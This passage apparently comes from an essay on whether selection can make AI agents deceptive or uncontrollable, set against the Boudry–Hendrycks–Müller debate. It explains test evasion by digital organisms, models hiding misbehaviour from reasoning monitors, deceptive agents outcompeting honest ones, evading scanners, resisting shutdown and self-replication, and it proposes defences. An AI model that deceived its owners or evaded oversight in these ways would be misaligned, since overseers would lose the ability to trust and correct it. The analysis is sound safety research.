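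He next gave the test environment the same random inputs as the ordinary one, so that organisms could no longer tell the two apart. This slowed the rise but did not stop it. Organisms evolved to perform the beneficial tasks only some of the time, at random. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking harmless during its test, and if it passed, it could then benefit from them. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent while the organisms were running, and deleting any organism that was about to copy itself faster than its ancestors.

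Repeating the test would have helped mainly against organisms that perform the tasks often. An organism that performs them half the time has about one chance in a thousand of passing ten independent tests, while one that performs them 5% of the time has about a 60% chance. Repeated testing therefore limits how often a hidden behaviour can occur. That may be enough when the risk is a slightly faster organism, but not when it is an agent that empties a bank account one time in twenty.

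No organism here needed to know about the test, as with the reworded shortcuts that got past the invoice site's scanner. This is evasion by the functional standard in the third premise, and Ofria's own control created the pressure for it.

Other cases in the same collection involve something that looks like deceit. In one experiment, small wheeled robots with blue lights had to find food and avoid poison. Some evolved to treat a blue light as a sign of food, and competing robots then evolved to switch on their lights beside the poison. In another project, researchers evolved repairs for faulty programs and scored each by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and many programs that were still broken then got perfect scores, because the scoring routine gave full marks when it found nothing to compare.

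These are anecdotes, so we can't tell from them how often evolution produces such results. Lehman and colleagues collected them from the original scientists because these surprises rarely appear in published papers. They suspect that the most common surprise in the field is that researchers select for something other than what they intended. A few well-understood cases are enough for the argument, which is only that selection can have this effect.

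### Whether deception needs an interest

The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce deception without intent, but he doesn't think that current language models deceive anyone. *What Does AI Want?* defines deception as sending false information in a way that benefits the sender's own survival or reproduction. A moth's deceptive wing markings fit this definition even though the moth has no idea what it is doing, because genes for better markings leave more copies. Boudry argues that a language model's spread after deployment doesn't depend on whether it fools people. In his view, a model that lies is continuing a familiar kind of text, much as it would if it declared undying love in a romance.

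Drexler supports this view by contrasting what evolution and AI development select for. Evolution selects whole organisms, so the abilities that persist are mostly ones that helped them survive and reproduce. AI developers select components, keeping weights that reduce errors on training tasks, network designs that learn efficiently, and training methods that reliably give useful results. None of these criteria rewards a system for preserving itself. A product may also combine dozens of models that run for one job and then stop, in which case it isn't clear what entity would survive.

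Drexler accepts that an AI system can act to protect itself. Language models learn from the writing of people who want to live and to have power, and they can reproduce the patterns in that writing. He considers this behaviour contingent on particular training and design choices, and he expects it to be easier to correct than a drive the whole system was built around.

The reply is that a functional definition of deception is enough for predicting harm. By this definition, behaviour is deceptive if it reliably gives people false beliefs and has its effect through those beliefs. If an invoice agent reports that it has checked forty suppliers when it has checked none, the owner will make the same bad decisions whether or not the agent has a stake in them. In a passage Boudry quotes, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, similarly defends talk of AI motives as "useful and predictive".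 Müller and colleagues reply to Boudry that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training.

There is little disagreement that behaviour alone can cause harm. Boudry grants that the mere appearance of deception can be worrying enough, and remarks that a virus can wreak havoc without wanting to kill anyone. Drexler worries mainly about systems without hostile aims. He points to social-media algorithms that developers optimised for engagement, which he says caused addiction and polarisation by doing exactly what they were selected to do.

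Interests matter more for predicting what happens next. Suppose the invoice agent makes false reports because a phrase in its prompt reads like the start of a story about a lazy clerk. Rewriting the phrase will probably end them. Suppose instead that customers copy the agents whose reports are reassuring, whether or not they are true. The owner can rewrite her own agent, but the others remain, and customers will also copy any new wording that produces reassuring reports. Someone who cares only about harm therefore still has reason to ask, as Boudry and Drexler do, what has been selected.

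Their answer fits the weights of a deployed model better than it fits an agent configuration. In the second case, a prompt's share of the site depends on whether its reports satisfy people, which is the kind of feedback Boudry asks for. He would call the customers breeders and the result domestication, but that is a different objection. *Self-Concern Across Scales* makes the broader claim that AI agents typically undergo no heritable mutation and have no selective fitness, which is hard to reconcile with the markets Pilgrim and colleagues ran.

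Even weights are subject to feedback during training. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. No model reproduced, and Drexler could fairly call this selection on parameters, but it still selected for concealment.

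Boudry also holds that a properly Darwinian account of deception requires deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, with the deceptiveness inherited and beneficial in the environment where selection takes place. The robots that lit up beside the poison come close to meeting this standard. No comparable record exists for deployed AI agents, so the evidence for the third premise comes mainly from organisms and from programs in laboratories.

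### From harm to catastrophe

Rabies kills tens of thousands of people a year but does not threaten humanity. A catastrophe, meaning harm to a whole society or species, requires much more than harmful behaviour. Its cause must reach most of the victims before they can respond, and keep going as they die or fight back.

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers can't become an existential threat unless they learn to copy themselves completely without human help. This is a reasonable condition for danger from selection, but it doesn't cover a deliberate adversary, who might do enormous damage with one powerful system. *Robot Evolution* considers a lower level of harm. It suggests that evolved robots with only the intelligence of animals could do significant damage because they have bodies, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do.

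Some biological evidence is reassuring. Boudry observes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. Tierra shows one reason. Ray (1996) reports in *Lotka-Volterra cycles* that the parasites couldn't displace their hosts because they needed the hosts' copying routine. When hosts became scarce, parasites failed to copy themselves, the hosts recovered, and the cycle began again.

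This protection lasts only as long as the dependence does. The hyper-parasites in Tierra could copy themselves without help, and Ray reports that they drove the parasites they exploited to extinction. Chytrid fungus, which infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians, is a similar case in nature. It can live on many species, some of which tolerate it, so it doesn't die out when it destroys a more vulnerable one. Biologists blame it for severe declines in many amphibian species and the loss of some, although they disagree about how many.

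Even a parasite that depends on a single host species may drive it to extinction, because selection favours traits that help the parasite reproduce now, whatever their later effects. Frozen Evolution's *A parasite must not exterminate its host species* describes how parasite and host numbers can swing more and more widely until the parasite, or both, dies out. Biologists no longer think that parasites tend to become harmless over time. The lecture notes *Host populations* cite a laboratory study in which a parasitic worm reduced a population of mice by 90%. The mouse population survived, but the same loss among humans would be a catastrophe.

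Lo and Zhao build AI's dependence on humans into a mathematical model. Some AI systems in it use resources to help people, while others use everything they have to copy themselves, which harms people. The harm grows as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. Occasionally, a shared failure hits many AI systems at once. If only humans can restore them, a shrinking human population restores fewer, so AI becomes scarcer and the harm declines. Under the model's assumptions, AI then can't drive humans to extinction, though the human population won't necessarily grow. If AI can recover and expand without human help, humans can die out, even though no AI system in the model reasons about them.

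The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that an efficiently self-replicating AI will sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival, because it shares those resources with people. This prediction depends on the same condition, that the AI can keep running without people. Copies that need people to run the power stations and pay for the servers would start to fail before they had used up all the shared resources, though they could still do great damage before then.

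### What the record of malware is worth

Computer viruses are perhaps the closest thing to AI systems that spread uncontrolled. Boudry points out that attackers and defenders have been competing for decades without a truly catastrophic result. A new virus may have the advantage for a time, and some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders catch up long before every computer is infected. He expects the same with AI, and thinks well-behaved AI systems will be needed to hunt down badly behaved ones. He thinks only extremely rapid self-improvement could turn a slight lead into a permanent victory, and he considers that very implausible.

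The record is less reassuring about evolution than about attack. Ray wrote in 1991 that computer viruses copy themselves but, fortunately, don't evolve, because almost any random change to a working program in ordinary machine code breaks it. A virus that rewrites itself does so in ways its author built in. So defenders have mostly been competing with human programmers, who need time to think of something new. Ray kept his own digital organisms inside a simulated computer, partly because programs that evolved on real machines might be hard to eradicate.

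Agent configurations are much less brittle than machine code, and language models already write many of the variants. Suppose defenders need a week to respond to each new variant. If a programmer produces one a month, the defenders are ahead most of the time. If a population of agents produces a successful variant every hour, 168 more will have appeared by the time the defenders have dealt with the first.

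That calculation assumes that defenders stay slow and that each variant needs a separate response. But defenders can use the same language models, and one good measure may stop thousands of variants, as a bank's payment limit does whatever prompt an agent is given. Faster variation therefore doesn't settle who would win, but it does make decades of mostly hand-written viruses weak evidence about populations that produce their own variants. The malware record also covers only programs on computers that people were free to switch off and clean. Businesses might not be as free to do that with agents they had come to rely on.

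### What intelligence adds

Selection without intelligence often produces solutions that work only in the conditions where they evolved. Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that could tell two signals apart perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory and on the particular chip he had used. Ofria's first evaders had the same weakness. They recognised one fixed set of inputs, so their trick failed when he changed the inputs. Others then evolved a better trick, but that took more mutations and more copying. An intelligent adversary can expect the test to change and prepare for it.

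Intelligence also makes it easier to reach solutions whose intermediate steps reduce fitness. Richard Lenski and colleagues evolved digital organisms in an environment where the hardest task was determining whether two numbers were equal. The ability appeared in only about half of their populations. In several cases the line of descent included mutations that reduced the organisms' fitness, two of them by half. Such lineages survived by luck until a later mutation made the earlier one useful. A programmer who understands the goal can make both changes at once.

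The most important thing intelligence adds may be a way to escape dependence. Rabies can't switch to another way of spreading if animals stop biting. People could change prey, invent weapons and move to new continents, and Boudry treats them as the exception to his rule about predators because human hunters drove several species of large animals to extinction. He adds that those animals were no match for humans, whereas uncontrolled AI would face competition from AI on the human side. Intelligence could similarly free an AI system from its dependence on people if it allowed the system to earn money, rent its own servers and repair itself after failures. Müller and colleagues fear that deception would help AI systems acquire such abilities, including the ability to copy themselves with heritable changes. Each of these steps is uncertain, but any of them would be much harder for an unintelligent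 replicator.

Intelligence alone doesn't make a system dangerous. Chess programs have long played better than any grandmaster, and Boudry notes that they have become no harder to control. A chess program can only move pieces, so its skill gives it no way to hurt anyone. The invoice agent is far worse at chess, but it can cause harm because it can send money.

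## Whether human control over copying keeps selection harmless

The invoice agent can send money, but it can't copy itself. Customers make the copies, and the company can delete any it dislikes. Farmers have had similar power over sheep and cattle for thousands of years, and those animals became easier to handle. Hendrycks, however, expects competition to favour harmful AI systems even while people do the copying. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that human control over copying changes what selection produces.

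### From competition to selfish traits

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. He uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would leave fewer copies, so it wouldn't last. In the same sense, an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly.

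The second claim depends on how competing companies behave. At first, supervisors check an agent's work carefully. After months without finding a mistake, the company drops the checks to save money. Later it replaces detailed instructions with open-ended tasks, such as planning a marketing campaign based on past successes, and gives the agent a bank account or the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose business to companies that do.

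Hendrycks expects certain traits to spread under these conditions, such as being hard to switch off. If a company can remove one agent with a click, but removing another would disrupt its daily work, it is more likely to remove the first. Neither agent needs to want to survive for this to happen. He argues that a careful developer can't prevent this alone, because others will build less scrupulous agents that outcompete the careful developer's. He allows that unprecedented global coordination could restrain the competition.

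He also draws on the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself and could master other games too, but it was much harder to explain. Large language models acquired abilities that their developers had not planned and that people discovered only after release. This history is good evidence that developers have traded transparency for performance, but much weaker evidence of growing selfishness, since AlphaZero is harder to understand than Deep Blue but has no greater tendency to avoid being switched off.

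### More and less Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development could satisfy Lewontin's three conditions for selection. But they object that very different processes satisfy these conditions, so the conditions alone don't predict which traits will evolve. They borrow the idea of "Darwinian spaces" from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who compares evolving populations along several dimensions, including how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how smoothly fitness changes as a design changes, and how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than luck.

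Some populations are typical cases of natural selection on most of these dimensions, while others barely qualify. Empires, for example, grow at different rates, but it is hard to say when one has reproduced.

A typical organism inherits its features from one or two parents, but AI developers borrow from competitors and from older systems, so lines of descent become tangled. Boudry and Friederich think this weakens natural selection. That seems doubtful, because although tangled descent makes it harder to say which lineage is winning, useful parts can still spread, as resistance genes do among bacteria.

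The most important dimension for their argument is direction by intelligent agents. Engineers can direct variation by making changes they expect to work, and they can direct selection by deciding which variants to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider directing selection more important, because the population moves towards what the selectors want even if every change is random.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI meets the minimal definition, which covers dairy cows as well as wolves, but then predicts traits that wolves have and cows mostly lack. They report that he sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. They agree that the same equations cover both, but they think the difference decides whether AI will become selfish.

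### Domestication

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so many biologists regard them as only partly domesticated. Dogs are a clearer case. Breeders have selected many kinds for meekness and obedience, and people often kill a dog that attacks them or keep it from breeding. This is differential reproduction by Lewontin's standard, and it selects against selfishness. If animals escape and breed without human control, they "go feral", and blind selection takes over again.

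By this standard, Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI domesticated. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not emerge from GPT-4 competing in the wild against other language models. Developers also generally try to weed out systems that show signs of deception or power-seeking.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while fully controlling their reproduction. They therefore conclude only that human control makes it unlikely that AI will evolve its own drives to survive and dominate. People can still breed something harmful, knowingly or not. For example, customers chose every copy of the quick agents on the invoice site, and those agents pay forged bills.

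One objection is that an AI system that already had selfish aims might work out what its breeders wanted and hide those aims. Boudry and Friederich agree that such a system would try to subvert its own domestication, but point out that the objection assumes the selfishness it was supposed to explain. For selection to explain it, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without provoking developers to select against the trait. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this. They don't rule out catastrophic deception that arises in some other way, but they would not call it Darwinian. The distinction matters to the defender because a system that hides its aims from the start is an adversary and calls for worst-case analysis.

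Boudry and Friederich also agree with part of Hendrycks's argument. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time over many generations, they would probably evolve something like an animal's drives. They might then fight attempts to reprogram them or switch them off, which would be a grave danger to society.

Boudry and Friederich think that even AI that escaped human control might not evolve blindly, because an intelligent system could plan its own successors. Those successors would then be selected to serve the AI's goals, and people might not like the result any better than that of blind selection. Boudry and Friederich accept that such scenarios need to be taken seriously, but regard them as a different problem from the one Hendrycks describes.

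### When markets reward safety

Competition can also make products safer. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, who care a great deal about safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures at the airline, and Boudry and Friederich note that the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although early critics expected competition for cheap reactors to erode safety standards.

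Boudry and Friederich say these examples depend on safety affecting which products succeed, through customers' preferences, strict regulation or liability for damage. Air travel meets this condition unusually well, because crashes are widely reported and people know which airline was responsible. But an owner who loses £10 a month to forged invoices may never notice, and if she does, she may not know which of her agents to blame. Markets therefore give much less protection against harm that buyers can't see or that falls on somebody else.

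AI also has a wider range of uses than aircraft and reactors. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as loss of coolant, but general-purpose AI can go wrong in so many ways that regulators may be unable to list them all. Boudry and Friederich reply that wide use also brings many kinds of testing, so people will select against many faults at once. They say this does not guarantee safety but gives no reason to expect AI to be selfish.

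Modern AI is also opaque, meaning that even its makers don't fully understand how it works. Boudry and Friederich compare AI developers to plant breeders before modern genetics, who knew what they wanted but not how inheritance worked. Potato breeders sometimes revived a dormant gene and got a poisonous crop. The potatoes had not evolved a desire to kill people, so the example supports the claim that opaque breeding differs from blind selection. But it also shows that breeders with full control over copying can still produce something harmful when they don't understand what they are copying.

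### Breeding for wool and breeding for intelligence

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same division, between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, but they are less confident that breeding is safe. Boudry answered their *PNAS* article in May 2026 with an essay, a version of which appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He later condensed the essay into a commentary for *PNAS*, which printed the three scientists' reply in July.

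Their main objection is that AI developers, unlike sheep farmers, select for cognitive ability. Better wool doesn't help a sheep escape, so farmers can improve wool for centuries without losing control of the flock. Müller and colleagues write, in a passage Boudry quotes, that selecting for cognitive ability closes "the very gap that enables human control". The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that breeding has generally made animals more controllable, whereas selection for intelligence will make AI better at deceiving people and escaping.

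Boudry answers with his example of chess programs, which grew stronger for decades without becoming harder to control. He argues that intelligence alone doesn't produce a desire to survive or dominate. Somebody has to program that desire, or it has to arise over thousands of generations of blind selection.

The example doesn't fully answer the objection, because skill at chess, like wool, gives its bearer no way to affect who copies it. But if developers select an agent for finding and repairing weaknesses in software, the same skill could help it get past the restrictions on its own access. Even if it never does so, the developers can no longer rely on it being unable to.

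Breeders can also select for obedience as well as ability, as they did with dogs. Boudry cites Will Rinehart, who argues that AI companies are racing towards better alignment, meaning closer agreement between what a system does and what people want. Models have scored better on alignment tests over time, and competition has encouraged companies to build better alignment tools. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues counter that usefulness and controllability conflict. On the invoice site, an agent that asks about every payment is easy to control but tiresome to use. The company can select for both qualities only as long as some agents combine them well.

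The thousands of generations that Boudry requires might not take long. Hendrycks suggests that AI could go through several generations in minutes. At one generation a minute, a thousand would take less than seventeen hours. Selection can't always work that fast, though, because differences between variants take time to affect how often each is copied. If an agent's advantage appears only in its owner's monthly accounts, a thousand rounds of selection on that advantage would take more than eighty years.

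### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues also think Boudry and Friederich assume too much central control. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public, and many hobbyists, firms and users decide which versions spread. Boudry quotes them as saying that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A developer may select for docility, but a social platform may then select versions for the attention they attract, and criminals may select them for attacking computers. Each later stage of selection can bring back traits the developer tried to remove.

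Boudry replies that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a common plan, often without thinking about it, and dog owners bred their animals in many directions. He argues that varied preferences should make all AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. He says that if people breed AI to be addictive, the result is a social harm that comes from human intentions, as when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive.

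Variety protects a population only against traits on which the breeders disagree. Suppose ten groups of customers want agents for ten different jobs, but all ten prefer agents that ask fewer questions. The agents will come to differ in most respects, but they will all ask fewer questions. If agents had been catching forged invoices by asking those questions, every group will lose that protection, and the company can't count on one group's agents to catch the forgeries that another's miss.

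Human choice also doesn't imply that anybody intended the result. Darwin described "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by keeping the individuals they like, without planning the result. Tobacco companies wanted their customers addicted, but nobody in the market that Pilgrim and colleagues built wanted bad arithmetic. Boudry is right that selection by many people differs from selection by nature, because people can notice a bad result and change what they choose. But Müller and colleagues are right that this gives no single person control. The company could ban a trait across the site, while an individual customer could only stop copying it herself.

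### Judging AI by its outward behaviour

Breeders can select only on what they observe. In their reply, Müller and colleagues say that tests of increasingly complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", which in biology refers to an organism's observable features rather than its genes. Such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Their original article, as Boudry quotes it, also mentioned hidden triggers, inputs that set off a behaviour nobody has seen in ordinary use and that can survive safety training.

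Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but says the same was true of all breeding until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about their genes or their development in the womb.

The comparison with breeding leaves out how many identical copies of an AI system a company can make. Suppose an invoice agent sends a payment to the wrong account once in 10,000 payments. If the company tests it on 1,000 payments, it has about a 90% chance of seeing no errors. If a thousand businesses then each use the agent to make forty payments a week, they will see about four errors a week in total. A breeder can learn only a little about the rest of a litter from a fault in one puppy, because the puppies differ. Copies of an agent configuration have exactly the same faults, so a rare input that affects all of them could do so on the same day.

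Unlike a dog breeder, an AI company can also save every version, compare them line by line and go back to an earlier one within minutes. This helps most after somebody notices a failure, which may be too late if the first failure is catastrophic.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system Zhang and colleagues built in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks one agent as a parent and uses a language model to write a new version of that agent's code. It then tests the new version on programming tasks and keeps successful changes for later rounds.

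Müller and colleagues give it as an example of AI research "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. The search is open-ended, and the agents get better at coding, the same skill the system uses to improve agents, so a better agent may write better successors. This differs from ordinary breeding, where a maize plant with larger cobs is no better at breeding maize.

Boudry points out that people chose both tests for the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, which must fix software bugs in SWE-bench and solve coding problems in Polyglot. The scores largely determine which agents become parents. None of the agents reproduces in the wild or has escaped the criteria people set. Boudry credits the AI model Claude with the analogy that the Darwin Gödel Machine is to Tierra, Ray's world of self-copying programs, what a corn breeder is to a dish of bacteria under antibiotics.

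Boudry's classification fits the present facts better. People wrote the rule for copying and chose the tests, so this is breeding, even though the program runs each round without human approval. The agents have partly taken over variation, since they help decide what the next candidates look like. This classification would change if agents could alter the tests or make copies that stayed in use outside the archive.

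Müller and colleagues still have a point about where research is heading. Lo and Zhao note that Farmer and Belin foresaw in 1991 that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could pass from people to the organisms. This could happen in stages, with AI first writing the variants, then deciding how many to try, and later helping to judge them, so there may be no clear point at which breeding ends. Lo and Zhao also warn that when a system repeatedly improves itself, mistakes in how it judges improvements may persist from one generation to the next.

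### What competition did in three experiments

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also tested directly whether competition makes AI systems behave badly. El and Zou had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, while other language models played members of the public and chose the messages they preferred. They then trained the writing models on the audience's responses. In the results they highlight, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In the elections, votes rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, though the absolute increase in disinformation may have been small if it was rare to begin with. The models misbehaved in these ways even when instructed to stay truthful.

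The audience selected messages, and El and Zou trained each model to write more messages like the winners. No model became more common by being copied more than another. The researchers also controlled every step, and they wanted the models to win approval, not to lie. Simulated audiences may be easier to mislead than real customers or voters, so the percentages don't apply directly to them.

The bidding agents in Ying and colleagues (2026) came to misrepresent their abilities. Each agent adapted by learning from its own results, so the deception required no copying.

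*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025, revised 2026) uses two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to examine agents that keep adapting after their developers have trained them to follow rules. In one part, an agent finds through repeated experience that breaking a rule can bring more reward than following it. In the other, agents in a group can learn from each other's successful violations. Agents that began by following the rules drifted towards breaking them, and successful violations spread through the groups.

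The first part is again individual adaptation. The second is closer to selection, because a strategy becomes more common by succeeding. Hendrycks would count it as selection, since his account of heredity includes imitation. But the agents remained the same and only their strategies spread, so a company that strictly controlled the copying of agents would not have stopped this.

These experiments support Hendrycks's claim that competition can produce deceptive behaviour more strongly than his claim that natural selection will cause it, because only Pilgrim and colleagues' market changed a population through selection among copies. The experiments also don't refute Boudry and Friederich, because the models learned to do what won approval, contracts or rewards, and none evolved a drive to preserve itself. But the experiments do show that harm can emerge while people keep full control over copying.

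### Control that is too weak, too strong or too brief

Control over copying also depends on how accurately people judge what they copy. In Lo and Zhao's mathematical model, people restrict AI systems that seem to serve themselves in ways that harm people. Selection in the model favours genuine compliance only within a range of penalties. Weak penalties don't outweigh the benefit of misbehaving, and if people judge imperfectly, strong ones can favour systems that merely appear compliant or that evade control.

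False alarms are one way this could happen. In this invented example, careless invoice agents would leave an average of 2.0 copies if the company did nothing, honest ones 1.5 and evasive ones 1.4. Evasive agents do careless work in a way the scanner can't detect. The scanner flags 80% of careless agents, 10% of honest ones by mistake, and no evasive ones. The company then blocks some share of the flagged agents' copies. Each row gives the average number of copies that remain.

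| Share of copies blocked | Careless | Honest | Evasive | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.68 | 1.47 | 1.40 | Careless |
| 50% | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.40 | Honest |
| 100% | 0.40 | 1.35 | 1.40 | Evasive |

Honest agents outcompete the others if the company blocks between about 35% and 67% of a flagged agent's copies. Above 67%, false alarms reduce an honest agent's copies more than evasion reduces an evasive agent's. If the company cut false alarms to 5%, honest agents would still leave about 1.43 copies on average under the strictest penalty, and would again outcompete the others. A more accurate scanner can therefore do more good than a harsher penalty.

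Control may also have to last. In the model of Lo and Zhao, restrictions can make helpful behaviour common, but once people lift them, selection again favours whatever spreads best, and the helpful behaviour gradually erodes unless people still reward helpful systems in some other way. This may take a while. One reader of Boudry's essay commented that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them. But a trait could disappear faster where someone can remove it by deleting a sentence from a prompt.

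The people who select AI systems also compete with each other. Careful judgement takes time and money, while everyone may share the benefit of better-behaved AI. Lo and Zhao find that when people share the benefit equally, selection favours those who do not contribute to it. For example, a customer who spends a day checking an agent before recommending it improves the whole site for everyone, including rivals who did not lose a day's work. Human breeders could therefore keep the formal power to choose but use it less and less carefully.

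### How much precaution

Neither side can say when uncontrolled evolution might begin, and they also disagree about how to act without knowing. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on environmental protection, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when serious or irreversible damage threatens. They add that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable response is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

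Boudry objects that the principle covers the dangers of a new technology but not the harm of doing without it. He blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution. He also argues that people died because Denmark and other countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine for fear of blood clots, which COVID itself caused far more often. He allows that a catastrophic and irreversible risk might justify a special rule. But he questions whether expertise in machine learning qualifies someone to predict what AI systems will want, and thinks psychologists and biologists should have more say.

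His objection applies better to the stronger rule than to the Rio wording, which asks only for cost-effective measures and so already requires some weighing of costs. Planning for the worst outcome that any expert expects also makes the policy depend heavily on who counts as an expert, since adding one more pessimistic expert can change it. The opposite mistake is to wait for proof, which might not arrive until self-copying systems had spread too widely for anyone to remove.

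Müller and colleagues had also asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", after the city where the COVID pandemic began. Boudry called this analogy overblown, because the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while AI has been domesticated throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was that scientists had already known the routes by which new animal diseases reach people, and that stricter regulation could have limited them. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped every route in advance, and expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AI would cause trouble.

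The practical disagreement is smaller than this suggests. AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, though not as a result of evolution. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, and thinks it plausible that some will eventually get loose through accident or malice. Society would lose little from such a ban, since few people need an agent that copies itself without permission. It would lose much more from restrictions on breeding, because developers already use breeding to improve prompts and models.

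Regulators would still need to tell breeder settings from ecosystem settings. In a letter published a week after the July reply, Rana and Singh call the distinction especially useful but say that it will remain difficult to govern without measurable thresholds. The invoice site would be hard to classify, since customers make thousands of copies that nobody at the company has examined.

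## Defences designed against selection

Selection needs copying, inheritance, variation and unequal success, and removing any one of them stops it. The invoice company can't remove any of the four, because customers come to the site to copy and edit agents and prefer some to others. It can weaken all of them, though each needs a different kind of defence.

Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that they no longer favour deception and loss of control. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists their measures in more detail. A person would have to approve any step an AI system takes to deploy or host itself, reviewers would check where adapters and merges came from, and routine tests would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. The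 list also includes licensing, staged releases and audits, which a regulator might want even for a system that never evolves.

### Checking whether a system can evolve

A regulator has to know which systems need such controls before imposing them. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" to determine whether the system around a model contains a working evolutionary loop. Existing assessments cover whether the model is capable, biased, deceptive or open to misuse. The proposed assessment covers five properties, which the invoice site has to different degrees.

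| Property | On the invoice site |
|---|---|
| Agents can copy themselves or start new instances | No, customers make the copies |
| Prompts, memory, tools or other parts persist in the copies | Yes |
| Something produces variation | Yes, mainly customers' edits |
| Something selects among the variants | Yes, customers' choices and the ranking program |
| Agents can act on the outside world | Yes, through a mailbox and a bank |

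The site lacks only the first property, self-copying, but selection still works there because customers copy the agents. Rana and Singh don't say how many of the properties should trigger controls. A regulator who treated self-copying as essential would clear the site, so it would be safer to ask whether agents get copied at all, no matter who copies them.

For high-impact systems, they want release to depend on explicit thresholds:

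- The system can't acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision.
- Every variant carries a signature that the developer can revoke.
- Agents run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems.
- An independent system logs risky uses of tools.
- The system passes shutdown tests that the developer specified in advance, including under conditions unlike those it was trained for.

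An inspector could check most of these with a yes-or-no question, but none includes a maximum number of copies or a minimum share of harmful copies that a defence must catch.

### Limiting copying

A limit on copying has to cover every way of making a copy. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) lists several, including launching another instance, moving to another host, creating a modified successor and passing on saved working state. If the invoice company removed the site's copy button, customers could still paste a prompt into a new agent. The company would do better to control something that every working copy needs, such as a connection to a bank. It could cap the number of connections or have a person approve each one.

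These controls prevent a copy from ever working, but sites with thousands of new copies a day often have to rely on removing copies that already exist. An invented example shows how removal can go wrong. Each agent makes ten copies and then goes out of use. A scanner removes 99% of ordinary copies but only 50% of evasive ones, which inherit wording that the scanner often misses. On average, an ordinary agent therefore leaves 0.1 surviving copies and an evasive agent leaves five. The site starts with a million ordinary agents and one evasive agent.

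| Generation | Ordinary | Evasive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,001 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 5 | 100,005 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 25 | 10,025 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125 | 1,125 |
| 4 | 100 | 625 | 725 |
| 5 | 10 | 3,125 | 3,135 |
| 6 | 1 | 15,625 | 15,626 |

Over four generations the scanner cuts the population by more than 99.9%, but by then 86% of the remaining agents are evasive. The total soon grows about fivefold per generation and reaches nearly two million by the ninth. Anyone who watched only the total would notice the problem late. The company would get an earlier warning if people inspected a random sample of the agents that passed the scan, since the evasive share is already 11% in generation three.

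The scanner doesn't have to be perfect to prevent this. If each agent makes R copies and removal catches a share c of them, the agent leaves R(1 − c), so the population shrinks only when

c > 1 − 1/R

With ten copies each, the scanner must catch more than 90% of them, even for the variant it is worst at catching. With fewer than two copies each, catching 50% is enough, so a limit on copying can make a mediocre scanner adequate.

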